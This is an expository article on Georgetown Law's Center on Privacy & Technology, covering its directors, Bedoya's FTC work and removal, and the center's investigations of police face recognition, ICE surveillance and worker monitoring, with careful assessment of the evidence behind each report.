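# The Directors of Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy and Technology and Their Work on Surveillance

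## The center and its directors since 2014

The Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown Law, which also calls itself the Privacy Center, is a research and advocacy group in Washington, D.C., that investigates surveillance by governments and companies. Alvaro Bedoya, a former Senate lawyer, founded it in 2014, and he, Laura Moy and Emily Tucker have each served as executive director. People outside privacy law mostly know the center for The Perpetual Line-Up, its 2016 investigation of police face recognition (software that searches stored images for likely matches to a face), and for its 2022 decision to stop using the term "artificial intelligence".

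### Work and funding

The Center on Privacy & Technology's *About Us* page describes it as a "think tank focused on privacy and surveillance law and policy". Its location is deliberate. According to the center's *Events* page, most of the country's leading privacy policymakers work within ten to twenty blocks of the law school, and most of the center's events are small, off-the-record gatherings.

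The center mainly produces long investigations. It says its staff want to "create" the policy cycle instead of reacting to it, and they pair each piece of research with proposals for legislators and affected communities. The website menu in the center's *Whole Worker Surveillance* lists ten reports. Several concern face recognition, in policing and at airport departure gates. Others cover deportation, the government's collection of immigrants' DNA, automation in the criminal legal system and the monitoring of workers. One is about how to build inclusive tech policy organizations, not surveillance.

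From 2015 to 2019, the center ran a joint course with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that ended with students presenting privacy bills. Since 2020, it has run a practicum called Surveillance and Civil Rights. Its conference series, "The Color of Surveillance", covered the surveillance of African Americans in 2016, immigrants in 2017, religious minorities in 2018, and poor and working people in 2019. Two later conferences dealt with the policing of abortion and with resistance to surveillance. The series title reflects the center's founding idea that surveillance most heavily affects people of color, immigrants and other marginalized groups.

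Georgetown houses the Center on Privacy & Technology but does not pay for its programs, which are funded by foundation grants, individual donations and cy pres awards, according to the center's *Support* page. A cy pres award is money left over from a class action settlement that cannot be distributed to the class members, so a court can give it to a charity that serves similar people. The most recent award the center mentions came from the settlement over Google Street View, whose camera cars had collected data from private Wi-Fi networks. The philanthropic organization Luminate also funds the center and lists it on its website under *Center on Privacy and Technology*. Georgetown therefore has no program budget to cut if someone objects to a report, though the center has to maintain the support of its foundations.

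### Bedoya, Moy and Tucker

Bedoya came to the center from Congress. He began working for Senator Al Franken, a Minnesota Democrat, on Franken's first day in office, and became chief counsel to both Franken and the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology and the Law, which Franken chaired. He worked there on location tracking, transparency at the National Security Agency, and biometric technology such as face recognition and fingerprinting, according to a biography in the 2017 hearing files of the U.S. House of Representatives. He had therefore worked on face recognition before the center took it up. He also drafted parts of the USA FREEDOM Act, the 2015 law that reformed the National Security Agency's surveillance, according to *Alvaro Bedoya*, a speaker biography from Silicon Flatirons.

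Bedoya's title was founding executive director in both State of the Net's *Alvaro Bedoya*, a 2015 conference biography, and the House biography two years later. After 2018 he went by founding director, and he taught at the law school as a visiting professor and ran its Federal Legislation Clinic. Besides reports, his work with the center included joining civil rights coalitions to persuade some of the major platforms to change their rules on advertising payday loans, his colleague David Vladeck told The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper.

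Moy joined as deputy director in January 2017 and was executive director from August 2018 to July 2019, according to *Laura Moy*, her page in Justia's directory of lawyers. Two more reliable sources support the 2018 start. Georgetown Law's *New Faculty* (2019) states that she took over that year, and the Senate Commerce Committee's *Consumer Data Privacy* (2025), the printed record of a hearing on October 10, 2018, lists her as a witness and the center's executive director. She testified alongside the head of the European Data Protection Board about what Congress could learn from the new European and Californian privacy laws.

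Before law school, Moy did work closely related to the center's later subjects. At the Manhattan District Attorney's office, she analyzed cell phone location records and presented the results at trial. Recalling a defendant who might go to prison because of her analysis, she said, "No one's really double-checked my work." She left the executive director's post to run the law school's Communications & Technology Law Clinic, stayed on as the center's associate director, and is now its faculty director, according to Georgetown Law. In April 2023 she testified in the House about data brokers, the companies that trade in personal information.

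Tucker's official biographies don't say when she became executive director. Moy's term ended in July 2019, and Tucker held the post by 2022, when the center stopped using the term "artificial intelligence". The center listed her as executive director as of August 2026. She had previously been a teaching fellow and supervising attorney at the Federal Legislation Clinic, which Bedoya had directed.

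Unlike her two predecessors, who had both done policy work in Washington, Tucker spent ten years as what she calls a movement lawyer, someone who uses legal skills to support grassroots campaigns. She was policy director at Detention Watch Network, which opposes immigration detention, and now sits on its board. She was then senior staff attorney for immigrant rights at the Center for Popular Democracy. There she worked on sanctuary cities, police reform, non-citizen voting and publicly funded defense for people facing deportation. She has a master's degree in theological studies from Harvard and a law degree from Boston University, and held a Soros Justice Fellowship in 2021, according to Tech Policy Press' *Emily Tucker*.

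She is also an adjunct professor of law. Adjuncts at American law schools usually teach part-time and without tenure, and her main job is running the center, which depends on outside money. Georgetown Law describes her writing on policing technology as coming "from an abolitionist perspective", meaning that she wants to do away with prisons and policing as they now exist rather than improve them.

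### Bedoya at the FTC

President Biden nominated Bedoya in September 2021 to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition. The Senate confirmed him on May 11, 2022, with Vice President Kamala Harris casting the deciding vote, as Hendrix reported in *Alvaro Bedoya Confirmed As FTC Commissioner* (2022). His confirmation gave Democrats a 3-2 majority on the commission. He took office on May 16 for a term ending September 25, 2026. In its announcement, the FTC cited his work on the 2016 face recognition report.

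In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, Bedoya spoke on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) at a conference of privacy professionals. Many regulators were then asking what new law they needed, but Bedoya said that "AI is regulated" already, as Duball reported in *IAPP GPS 2023*. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair and deceptive trade practices whatever tool a company uses, so a company that deceives people with AI, or about AI, is liable. He thought the civil rights laws, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Housing Act applied to AI in the same way. He also warned companies that the FTC had "historically not responded well" to the defense that a product was a black box nobody could test. He considered the disagreement between excited journalists and dry technical experts irrelevant, since the law depends on how ordinary people understand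 a product. He used the term "AI" throughout, although his old center had stopped using it the year before.

Existing law may go unenforced even where it applies. The FTC's December 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid is the best evidence that the agency could enforce it. No federal statute governed face recognition in shops, so the FTC relied on its general power over unfair practices and on a data security order that had bound Rite Aid since 2010.

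The FTC alleged that Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. Two contractors helped it build a database of tens of thousands of images of "persons of interest", many of them low-quality pictures from security cameras, employees' phones and news stories. When the software reported a match, staff followed customers, searched them, ordered them out or called the police. Thousands of the matches were false. Some linked a customer to someone added to the database thousands of miles away, and the system flagged the same person at dozens of stores across the country. False matches were more likely at stores in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group than in areas where white people were. According to the complaint, Rite Aid did not test the software's accuracy before using it, ask its vendors whether they had tested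 it, or track the rate of false matches. Customers did not know about the system, and the company discouraged employees from mentioning it.

The settlement barred Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. The company also had to delete the images and any algorithms built from them, and tell its contractors to do the same. If it later used any other automated biometric system, it would have to notify people when it enrolled them and answer their complaints in writing.

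Bedoya published a separate statement, headed "Biased face surveillance hurts people," which The Record's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using AI facial recognition following abuses* quotes. He said that staff searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match, and that her mother missed work to comfort her. Staff searched or threw out other customers while they were with their bosses or co-workers, he said. He called the order "a baseline" for algorithmic fairness programs. Beyond giving notice, he said, companies should consider carefully how and when people can be enrolled in automated decision-making systems, especially those that can cause them substantial injury.

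All of this rests on a complaint that ended in a settlement, so no court tested the facts. Rite Aid disagreed with the allegations and said that the program was a pilot in a limited number of stores, which it had stopped more than three years earlier, before the FTC began investigating. Hundreds of stores could still be a limited number for a chain with about 2,000. The timing is more awkward for the argument Bedoya made the previous April because, if Rite Aid is right, the FTC enforced existing law against the company only after it had used the software for eight years and then stopped. Bedoya was one of three commissioners who voted unanimously to bring the case.

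By November 2024, Bedoya saw workplace surveillance as an area where existing law might not be enough. In *Life in Hawtch-Hawtch*, a speech at New York University, Bedoya (2024) argued that some of this surveillance could count as an unfair trade practice. Under the statute, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. Bedoya set each part of this test against a common belief about workplace technology: that it helps workers, that it gives them control over their time, and that it works.

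His examples came from warehouses, ride-hailing and call centers. The average call center uses five forms of surveillance on its employees, he said, and in a 2017 survey of more than 2,000 call center workers, 58% said a doctor had prescribed them medication for stress or anxiety. The most stressed workers tended to be the most heavily monitored. This is a correlation from a report written for the workers' union, and bad call centers may well both monitor workers more and cause them more stress. The evidence from warehouses is firmer. Washington State safety inspectors cited two Amazon warehouses in 2021 and 2022, finding a "direct connection" between the monitoring and discipline of workers and their injuries.

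The legal difficulty is that the test protects "consumers", and a warehouse picker is not obviously one. Benjamin Wiseman, who ran the FTC's privacy division, had argued earlier that year that people do not lose a consumer's protection when they walk into a factory, but his argument was not a ruling. Bedoya acknowledged that unfairness law "won't cover everything", and he asked legislators to pass worker privacy laws to fill the gaps. He spoke only for himself and accused no company of breaking the law. The center later published its own report on worker monitoring.

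### Dismissal and *Trump v. Slaughter*

In March 2025, before Bedoya's term ended, President Trump removed him and Rebecca Slaughter, the two remaining Democrats on the commission. Under the FTC Act, a president could dismiss a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump claimed none of these. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities and cited his powers under Article II of the Constitution, according to a summary by the law firm Duane Morris, *U.S. Supreme Court Invalidates "For-Cause" Removal Protections for FTC Commissioners* (2026).

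Both of them sued to get their posts back. Bedoya resigned on June 9, 2025, while the case was still open. He had gone without pay since March and could "no longer afford to go without any source of income for my family", as Arcieri reported in *FTC's Bedoya Steps Down While Still Suing Trump Over Dismissal* (2025). He meant to keep his claims alive, but a court could not restore him to an office he had given up. The judge dismissed his claims as moot and held that Slaughter could return to work, Mayer Brown (2026) explains. The ruling came on July 18, according to Ballotpedia. The anti-monopoly group American Economic Liberties Project had already announced on July 1, in *Former FTC Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya Joins Economic Liberties as Senior Advisor* (2025), that Bedoya was joining it to pursue public interest litigation for workers and small businesses.

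So the Supreme Court case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, carried only her name. On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled 6 to 3 that the limits on removing FTC commissioners were unconstitutional, overruling *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, the 1935 decision that had upheld them (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026). The 1935 decision had relied on a description of the FTC as partly a court and partly a legislature, with no executive power. Chief Justice Roberts rejected that description in the majority opinion because the FTC executes the law when it issues binding rules, judges violations in-house and files civil suits in federal court. The Court held that the president must be able to remove at will the officials who do this work. *U.S. Supreme Court Allows President to Remove FTC Commissioners* (2026), an alert from the law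 firm Wiley Rein, quotes the opinion: if "anything more is left of Humphrey's, we overrule it." In a companion case the same day, the Court kept the protections for governors of the Federal Reserve.

The FTC dates the end of Bedoya's service as a commissioner to his dismissal on March 18, 2025, while his present employer dates it to his resignation in June. These dates reflect the two sides' positions in the lawsuit. The 2026 ruling supports the FTC's date, though no court decided Bedoya's own claim on its merits.

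On the night of the ruling, he told the television host Rachel Maddow that his old agency had become a "billionaire's fan club", as Welch reported in *Maddow* (2026). At the time, two of the commission's five seats were filled, both by Republicans.

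## Public records: The Perpetual Line-Up

The center published its best-known investigation on October 18, 2016, while Bedoya was still its executive director. *The Perpetual Line-Up* (Garvie, Bedoya and Frankle, 2016) examined how state and local police were using face recognition. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had described the FBI's system that May. Nobody had done the same for police departments, though many of their systems were older and more heavily used than the FBI's. Clare Garvie, an associate at the center, led the records requests, and Jonathan Frankle was the center's staff technologist.

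### How they gathered the evidence

The authors sent 106 public records requests, which oblige an agency to release documents unless an exemption applies. They chose agencies that had visibly tried face recognition and added the 50 largest in the country. Each request asked for policies, training manuals, contracts, audit reports and agreements with other agencies. Ninety agencies gave a substantive answer, and 52 had used or acquired face recognition, though eight of those had since stopped. Because the authors sought out agencies that used face recognition, 52 out of 106 does not measure how common the technology was nationally.

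*The Perpetual Line-Up* counts more than 15,000 pages of responsive records. The center's press release, *Half of All American Adults are in a Police Face Recognition Database* (Georgetown Law, 2016), puts the total at over 17,000. The larger number probably covers the whole archive, since the endnotes also assign page numbers to some letters and interview notes.

The authors also interviewed police officials, researchers and engineers, and surveyed the laws of all fifty states. They visited the Michigan State Police and the sheriff's office in Pinellas County, Florida, which ran one of the oldest systems. Before publication they sent agencies draft profiles to correct.

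They used this information to build a scorecard that graded 25 agencies and the FBI green, yellow or red on seven criteria, including who was in the database, what legal standard a search had to meet and whether anyone audited the searches. They gave no grade for racial bias because they had too little information. Some red grades may reflect poor record-keeping, because the authors assumed that an agency did no audits if it sent no audit records and didn't refuse to provide them.

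Two of the biggest departments gave the center almost nothing. Los Angeles police had publicized their face recognition projects for a decade but found "no records responsive" to the request. New York's police refused, citing an exemption for non-routine techniques, and the center sued. By then, the center had learned from a Los Angeles County sheriff's document that a vendor had supplied New York with a system for over 2 million records and 12,000 users, according to The Intercept's *NYPD Refuses to Disclose Information About Its Face Recognition Program* (2017).

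### From a photo to a list of candidates

A search starts with a "probe" photo, such as a still from a cash machine's camera. The software finds the face, then scales, rotates and aligns it to match the position of the other faces in the system. It measures features such as eye position and skin texture, compares them with those in the stored photos, and gives each stored photo a similarity score. The officer gets either the few highest-scoring photos or every photo above a set score.

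These photos are candidates, and a person has to decide whether any of them is a match. A system that always returns its top results will return strangers whenever the right person isn't in the database. It can also miss someone who is in the database. In an FBI test on 926,000 photos, the right person appeared in a list of 50 candidates 86% of the time, so about one search in seven produced 50 wrong people. An agency can require higher match scores so that fewer innocent people are returned, but it will then miss more of the people it is looking for.

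Garvie and colleagues sorted police uses of face recognition by risk. They asked whether a search targeted one suspect or everyone who passed a camera, and whether the database held arrested people or ordinary drivers. They also considered whether the person could know about the search, whether it happened in real time, and whether police had long done something similar with fingerprints or DNA.

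| Risk | What police do | What the authors found | Rule they proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Search one person's photo against mug shots | 29 agencies | Reasonable suspicion, and only felonies if police are working from an image after the event |
| High | Search one person's photo against driver's license photos | 19 agencies in eight states | Approval by the state legislature, then a court order based on probable cause, mainly for serious crimes |
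| Very high | Scan the faces of everyone on camera | Five agencies that claimed to do it, had bought the technology or had shown interest in writing | A court order based on probable cause, only in life-threatening emergencies, for a set place and time |

Reasonable suspicion is what an officer needs to stop someone on the street. Probable cause is the higher standard for a warrant.

The evidence for the last row is weaker than for the others. One of the five is the Seattle region's emergency services agency, which asked vendors in 2012 for the ability to search live video. The Seattle police manual later prohibited connecting the system to live cameras. Only Los Angeles openly claimed to scan faces in real time.

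### The 117 million figure

*The Perpetual Line-Up* is most often quoted for its finding that over 117 million American adults, about one in two, were in a face recognition network, a set of photo databases that police can search by face. The report calculates this number from counts of licensed drivers, not from police records.

They first listed the states where police or the FBI could search driver's license photos or request a search. The GAO report, two newspaper surveys from 2013 and the authors' own research gave them 26 states. Federal highway statistics for 2014 showed 119,409,269 licensed drivers there, of whom 117,673,662 were adults. (The number they give for minors is off by 662, which makes no difference.) The Census Bureau estimated that the country had 245,273,438 adults, so the share is

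117,673,662 ÷ 245,273,438 ≈ 48%.

Newspapers had reported the same access in four more states, but the authors couldn't confirm it. Including those states would have raised the total to 129,280,396 adults, or 53%.

The calculation assumes that police could search the photo of every licensed driver in a listed state. It leaves out people whose only photo in a system was a mug shot and people with a state ID card but no license.

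"The Perpetual Line-Up" counts people whose photos police could search. No public data existed from which to count the people police suspected, misidentified or arrested. The FBI's figures show how different those numbers could be. Between August 2011 and December 2015, its face recognition unit ran 36,420 searches of state license and mug shot databases, and only 210 of them (0.6%) produced a likely candidate. The report could not determine how many of those 210 led to an actual identification.

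Press accounts blurred this. In *Here’s How Many Adult Faces Are Scanned From Facial Recognition Databases*, Roberts (2016) wrote in Fortune that police "regularly scanned" the 117 million faces. That's defensible if comparing a probe photo with all of a state's photos counts as scanning everyone in the state, but the center didn't know how often most states ran such searches. The center has also been imprecise. Its web page about the investigation, Georgetown Law's *The Perpetual Line-Up*, puts the share at "more than half", which is true only if the four unconfirmed states are counted.

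*The Perpetual Line-Up* estimated that about one in four state and local law enforcement agencies in the country (3,947 of 15,388, or 25.6%) could run or request a face recognition search. That count includes agencies that would first have had to request access, complete training or sign an agreement, so it measures availability rather than use.

### What the records showed about oversight

The findings about agencies' rules are firmer because they come from the agencies' own documents. At least 24 of the 52 agencies supplied no policy on face recognition and weren't clearly covered by another agency's. Only four had made a policy public. Thirteen clearly required officers to suspect someone of a crime before searching for that person, and none showed that it required a warrant. Agencies that searched driver's license photos were less likely to require suspicion than those that searched only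 mug shots.

Only one agency, the San Diego Association of Governments, had its policy approved by elected officials. The regional board that approves the policy is made up mostly of local elected officials. Police in San Diego County began using face recognition in 2012, before the policy took effect in April 2015. The press release misdescribed the approval as legislative approval "for its use", and The Intercept's *Study* (2016) incorrectly reported that the agency got approval before it started using face recognition.

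*The Perpetual Line-Up* also credited a single agency, Ohio's Bureau of Criminal Investigation, with expressly prohibiting the use of face recognition to track people for their politics or religion. This was generous, because the Ohio rule makes a very large exception. It calls such surveillance inappropriate "unless doing so furthers an official law enforcement activity".

Only two agencies had made their purchases depend on accuracy tests or thresholds. San Francisco's police demanded an error rate of 1% or better and repeated testing. Los Angeles County told bidders that it had no expectations for accuracy and asked them to "enlighten" it. The vendor FaceFirst advertised an identification rate above 95%, based on a test about a decade old, but its contract with San Diego disclaimed any promise of accuracy.

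The Perpetual Line-Up found only eight systems in which specialized staff routinely reviewed possible matches before passing them on, although police usually say that a human checks the results. In a study of Australian passport staff who used software from one of the same vendors, reviewers with limited training were right only half the time, no better than students. Specially trained examiners did about 20% better.

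Only nine of the 52 agencies said they audited officers' searches for misuse, and only the Michigan State Police supplied records showing that it did. Pinellas County's system handled about 8,000 searches a month. Its written policy made every mobile search "subject to audit", but the sheriff told the researchers, "We don't police our users."

### The evidence on racial bias

The center claimed that the software worked less well on Black people and that police were more likely to use it on them. The second claim has better support, because a mug shot database contains the people police have arrested. In Minnesota, for example, Black people were 5.4% of the population and 24.5% of those arrested in 2014.

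For its first claim, *The Perpetual Line-Up* relied mainly on a 2012 study, co-written by an FBI expert, that tested three commercial algorithms on Pinellas County mug shots. All three were 5 to 10% less accurate on Black people than on white people. One failed to identify 11% of white subjects and 19% of Black subjects.

These errors were misses, meaning the software failed to find the right person even though they were in the database. A miss doesn't by itself put an innocent person under suspicion, but the authors argued that it can do so indirectly, because a system that always returns a list will move other people up when it ranks the right person too low. That is plausible, but the study didn't measure it.

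The Perpetual Line-Up disclosed contrary evidence in an endnote. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that tests face recognition algorithms, had found that five of six algorithms recognized Black people more easily than white people. Three of the six were the same commercial products that the 2012 study tested. The report gave more weight to the 2012 study because NIST had given the question only one graph and a paragraph. That was a fair reason, but the main text should have been less certain than "Face recognition algorithms exhibit racial bias". The report's complaint about the lack of testing was better supported. NIST had tested for racial bias only once, and engineers at two leading vendors couldn't point to any internal test for it.

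### Limits, not a ban

"The Perpetual Line-Up" called police use of face recognition "inevitable" and said that the report "does not aim to stop it". It acknowledged that the technology had caught violent criminals and fugitives. About a third of its 30 recommendations would have restricted police use of face recognition, and most of the others dealt with testing, audits and transparency. Its main model was the Wiretap Act, the 1968 law that limits wiretaps to certain serious crimes and requires court orders.

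They drafted a bill for legislatures with the rules in the table above. It also called for public statistics on searches, regular audits and the removal of people from mug shot databases if they were found innocent or their charges were dropped. Drivers would get notice if their state allowed searches of license photos. Police would not need a court order in emergencies or to identify missing children, dead victims or people under lawful arrest.

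*The Perpetual Line-Up* recommended an outright ban only on using face recognition to track people because of their race, ethnicity, religion or politics. It recommended that police stop searching license photos until legislatures had voted on the practice, and it acknowledged that some communities might decide to reject real-time scanning.

The Perpetual Line-Up recommended that police departments publish their policies, get elected officials to approve them, train examiners and stop signing contracts in which the vendor disclaimed accuracy. It recommended that NIST test face recognition every year or two, include race, gender and age in the tests, and use conditions closer to real police work. It also recommended that vendors test their own products for bias and publish results on modern sets of photos.

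Making mug shots the default database would protect most drivers, but it would concentrate searches on the people whom police arrest most, who are disproportionately Black. Searching license photos spreads the burden more evenly because it includes nearly everyone. *The Perpetual Line-Up* acknowledged this problem but had no easy answer. Removing the mug shots of people who were never convicted would help, though it wouldn't correct for unequal policing.

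### Testing the claims of influence

When *The Perpetual Line-Up* came out, more than 50 civil liberties groups, which had seen advance copies, asked the Justice Department to investigate police face recognition. Senator Franken, Bedoya's former boss, promised to press for answers. Jason Chaffetz, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, praised the report and said Congress needed to keep overseeing the technology.

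Georgetown Law describes the House Oversight Committee's hearing of March 22, 2017, as "driven by our report". The official record partly supports this. The committee's hearing page, *Committee to Review Law Enforcement’s Policies on Facial Recognition Technology* (2017), lists the center's one-in-two estimate as the first item of background. Bedoya testified, and Representative Jim Jordan said he was working on model legislation with a Democratic colleague and with help from witnesses such as Bedoya.

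But Chaffetz was interested before the center published anything. The House Oversight Committee's transcript, *Law Enforcement's Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2018), lists a June 2016 letter requesting congressional oversight and a September 2016 letter to the FBI. In his opening statement, he said that 80% of the photos in the FBI's network were of non-criminals and that one search in seven failed. Both figures also appear in the center's report, but they rest on GAO data. Much of the hearing was about the GAO's findings, according to IAPP's *FBI facial recognition in spotlight at House Oversight hearing*. The center helped shape the hearing, but "driven" overstates its role.

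At the hearing, FBI witness Kimberly Del Greco defended the bureau, testifying that a search produces "an investigative lead only" and that someone has to investigate further before treating a candidate as identified. Her testimony addressed the fear that software alone decides whom to arrest, but not the finding that states searching the FBI's database received up to 50 candidates that no one at the FBI had reviewed.

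According to FedScoop, Del Greco also said that the FBI held only mug shots. Chaffetz told her that this wasn't true. Bedoya explained that Del Greco's answer depended on who owned the photos. The FBI's own repository consisted mostly of mug shots, but its agreements with states let it search license photos that the states kept.

Georgetown Law also credits the report with getting NIST to add regular checks for demographic bias to its testing. In June 2019 a NIST director told the same House committee that a report on demographic accuracy was due that fall, according to a hearing summary from the House Oversight Committee Democrats (2019). So NIST did take up the center's recommendation, but the summary doesn't include its reason, and many others were asking for the same thing by then.

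In October 2018, Congress required reporting on biometric checks of travelers, including ways to address matching errors related to race, gender or age, according to Biometric Update's *Legislation puts more scrutiny and analysis on TSA’s expanding use of biometrics*. The requirement is in section 1919 of that year's FAA Reauthorization Act and is now part of the U.S. Code. It is weak evidence of the center's influence on policing because it places no limits on police searches.

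In the states, the center claims credit for a Maryland bill based on its model and says the ACLU used its research to end face recognition on Vermont's license photos. The Vermont example is more persuasive because "The Perpetual Line-Up" had shown that the state's motor vehicle department was running searches for the FBI, in apparent breach of a state law against using biometrics to identify license applicants. Publicizing that was easier than passing a new law. The report was still circulating among lawmakers three years after its release, when the Utah legislature filed a copy with its 2019 interim papers.

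### What still holds

The finding on bias is now the most dated. In December 2019, NIST published its demographic study of 189 algorithms. The center's 2016 claim was based on misses, but NIST found much larger differences between groups in false matches. In database searches, Black women had higher rates of false matches, though some of the most accurate algorithms showed very small differences. Defenders of face recognition can therefore reasonably say that a department with a good product has largely dealt with bias in the software.

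This argument is stronger for algorithms than for policing. Police often search with dim, angled or blurry images, and a person still has to choose from the list. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, an innocent Black man, for stealing watches after a search using a poor image from a store's video returned his old driver's license photo. The Michigan State Police, which ran the search, had trained examiners and the only working audits that the center could document in 2016. Those safeguards didn't protect Williams from detectives who treated a lead as nearly proof. By early 2025, reporters had identified at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States that followed face recognition matches. The count is a minimum because defendants often don't learn that police used the software.

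The legal finding in *The Perpetual Line-Up* is out of date. In 2016 no state had a comprehensive law on police face recognition, and five regulated some part of it. By the end of 2024 about fifteen states had limits of some kind. Maryland passed its law that year, long after the first bill was introduced. The law restricts searches to listed crimes and bars police from relying on a match alone for probable cause. Congress had still not passed a law governing police face recognition searches.

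The center's figures for particular agencies are from 2016 and can't be taken as current. The FBI's record improved slowly. According to Biometric Update's *FBI and TSA legal footing criticized at House committee facial recognition hearings*, the GAO told Congress in June 2019 that the bureau still hadn't done enough to ensure accuracy, three years after the GAO first raised the problem, while Del Greco reported progress.

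## Later investigations and the move from regulating to opposing surveillance

In May 2019, while Moy was executive director, the Center on Privacy & Technology published two reports that called for a moratorium on police face recognition while communities and lawmakers decided whether to allow it at all. Less than three years earlier, in 2016, the center had not aimed to stop police from using the technology.

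*Garbage In, Garbage Out* was about the images that police use in face recognition searches. At least half a dozen departments permitted or encouraged searches using forensic sketches, which are drawn from a witness's memory and at best resemble the suspect. New York detectives once searched with a photo of the actor Woody Harrelson because they thought a suspected thief looked like him. *America Under Watch* showed that Detroit and Chicago had bought software that could scan faces on live video. The center's position therefore began to harden before Tucker took over.

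### ICE's records and spending

The center's next large records investigation examined Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that finds, detains and deports immigrants. For *American Dragnet*, Wang, McDonald and colleagues (2022) filed hundreds of public records requests over two years and reviewed more than 100,000 of ICE's spending transactions. Tucker was one of the four authors.

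When an agency refuses a records request about a program, its payments to contractors can still provide evidence of it. *American Dragnet* (2022) counted about $2.8 billion that ICE spent between 2008 and 2021 on new surveillance, data collection and data sharing. Government Executive (2022) reported that ICE spent about $96 million in those years on biometrics, which included fingerprinting and DNA tests as well as face recognition. That is equal to about 3% of the total, so face recognition was a small part of what ICE bought. The total depends on which contracts the report classed as surveillance, and payments don't show how often agents used what ICE bought.

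The best-known results are four shares of the adult population:

| Share of US adults | What the authors found | What the figure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | ICE has used face recognition to search through their driver's license photos | How many searches ICE ran and how many led to an arrest |
| 74% | ICE has access to their driver's license data | Whether anyone at ICE looked them up |
| 70% | ICE tracks the movements of cars in the cities where they live | How many of them drive, and how often ICE records their cars |
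| 74% | ICE could automatically learn their new address when they connected gas, electricity, phone or internet | Whether ICE did anything with the address |

Like the 117 million figure from 2016, these numbers mostly measure how many people a search could reach, so ICE could have "scanned" a third of adults without running many searches. They still show that ICE's systems covered most of the country, including citizens.

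ICE's arrests of at least 400 relatives of unaccompanied children are better evidence of harm, though the number is much smaller. When children cross the border alone, the Department of Health and Human Services interviews them to find relatives who could take them in. Under an information-sharing agreement, ICE used what the children and their families disclosed to find and arrest these relatives. Congress partly ended the arrangement, and the Biden administration later rescinded it.

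The authors also found a 2008 contract that gave ICE access to face recognition on Rhode Island's license photos. They treat it as the first known case of ICE running such searches. The earliest case the Center had previously known about was from 2014, according to the printed report, or 2013, according to the website. The contract proves that ICE had paid for access by 2008, but not that it had run any searches.

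Wang and colleagues claim that ICE evades state laws. After officials cut off ICE's access to one state-run driver database, its parent agency, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), nearly doubled its searches of a separate network. The timing suggests that ICE switched networks but doesn't prove it. Oregon lawmakers stopped the state from disclosing data to ICE, but the motor vehicle department soon signed agreements to sell license records to Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, the two main brokers that sell driver information to ICE. This looks more like a gap in the law, which the department then widened, than evasion by ICE.

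One of the better-supported findings is that ICE's surveillance was secretive. Most congressional leaders learned from a 2019 Washington Post story, based on the center's records, that ICE was searching driver's license photos. Zoe Lofgren, who chaired the House subcommittee on immigration, called the practice "a massive, unwarranted intrusion". By May 2022, Congress still hadn't held a full hearing on ICE surveillance.

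### Face recognition as evidence, and immigrants' DNA

Later in 2022, Garvie examined how far a court can trust a face recognition match, a question the 2016 report had addressed mostly through accuracy tests. She drew on 20,000 documents from public records requests and on research in computer science, forensic science and psychology, according to ASIS International's *New Research Identifies Weaknesses in Policies*.

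Her answer covers the whole process. The Center on Privacy & Technology's *A Forensic Without the Science* lists subjective judgment, cognitive bias, poor or manipulated images and weak software as sources of error, which can compound. If a blurry image puts a look-alike near the top of the list, an analyst who expects to find the culprit may choose him, and a witness may then pick him out of a photo lineup because he resembles the culprit. Testing the software alone would catch only the first error.

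Garvie concluded that face recognition, as police use it, is likely an unreliable source of identity evidence. According to Forensic Resources, a website for defense lawyers, she also thought the risk of bias might be impossible to remove because faces themselves contain biasing information. If she is right, the case for the testing, training and audits that the center recommended in 2016 is weaker, even though they can reduce errors.

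A review of existing research can explain how errors happen but can't measure how often. Garvie acknowledged this, writing that she knew of at least three wrongful arrests among thousands of cases and asking, "How many others have there been?" Three known wrongful arrests could mean that errors are rare or that most go unnoticed. The report came with a sample motion, affidavit and discovery request, so defense lawyers could challenge a match without waiting for a new law.

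*Raiding the Genome* (2024) extended the center's work on immigration to DNA and, in its subtitle, accused the government of "Abusing Its Immigration Powers to Amass DNA for Future Policing". A 2020 Justice Department rule had removed most of DHS's discretion to exempt people in civil immigration detention from DNA collection. Their profiles go into the FBI's national database, which police search when they investigate crimes. Showing that future policing was the purpose of the collection requires evidence beyond the rule and the database, such as internal memos.

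### What Whole Foods workers told the center

On September 8, 2026, the Center on Privacy & Technology published *Whole Worker Surveillance*, an illustrated zine about work at Whole Foods since Amazon bought the grocery chain in 2017. Stevie Glaberson, Tucker and the illustrator Tina Solki call it "creative nonfiction" based on real accounts. An ethics board approved the research plan in early 2024, and the center's staff then surveyed workers online and interviewed others over Zoom until 2026.

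The authors don't state how many workers took part or how they recruited them. They give sizes for only two groups in the survey, the 31 workers who believed Whole Foods monitored their in-person interactions and the 37 who believed it monitored their digital ones. The groups may overlap, so readers can infer only that at least 37 people answered.

| Surveillance made workers less likely to do this, or stopped them | Believed in-person interactions were monitored (31 workers) | Believed digital interactions were monitored (37 workers) |
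|---|---|---|
| Socialize with coworkers | 74% | 49% |
| Share general complaints about work | 68% | 46% |
| Discuss unionization | 68% | 65% |
| Report sexual harassment | 45% | 30% |
| Raise health and safety issues | 42% | 41% |

The 68% who were reluctant to discuss a union are 21 people. Even a random sample of 31 people would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, and nothing suggests that this sample was random. The percentages also leave out workers who didn't think Whole Foods was monitoring them, so they don't show how common the problem is across the company. The center consulted the Athena Coalition, which campaigns against Amazon, when it designed the study. If organizers passed the survey around, it would have reached a larger share of unhappy workers than a survey sent to a random list of staff.

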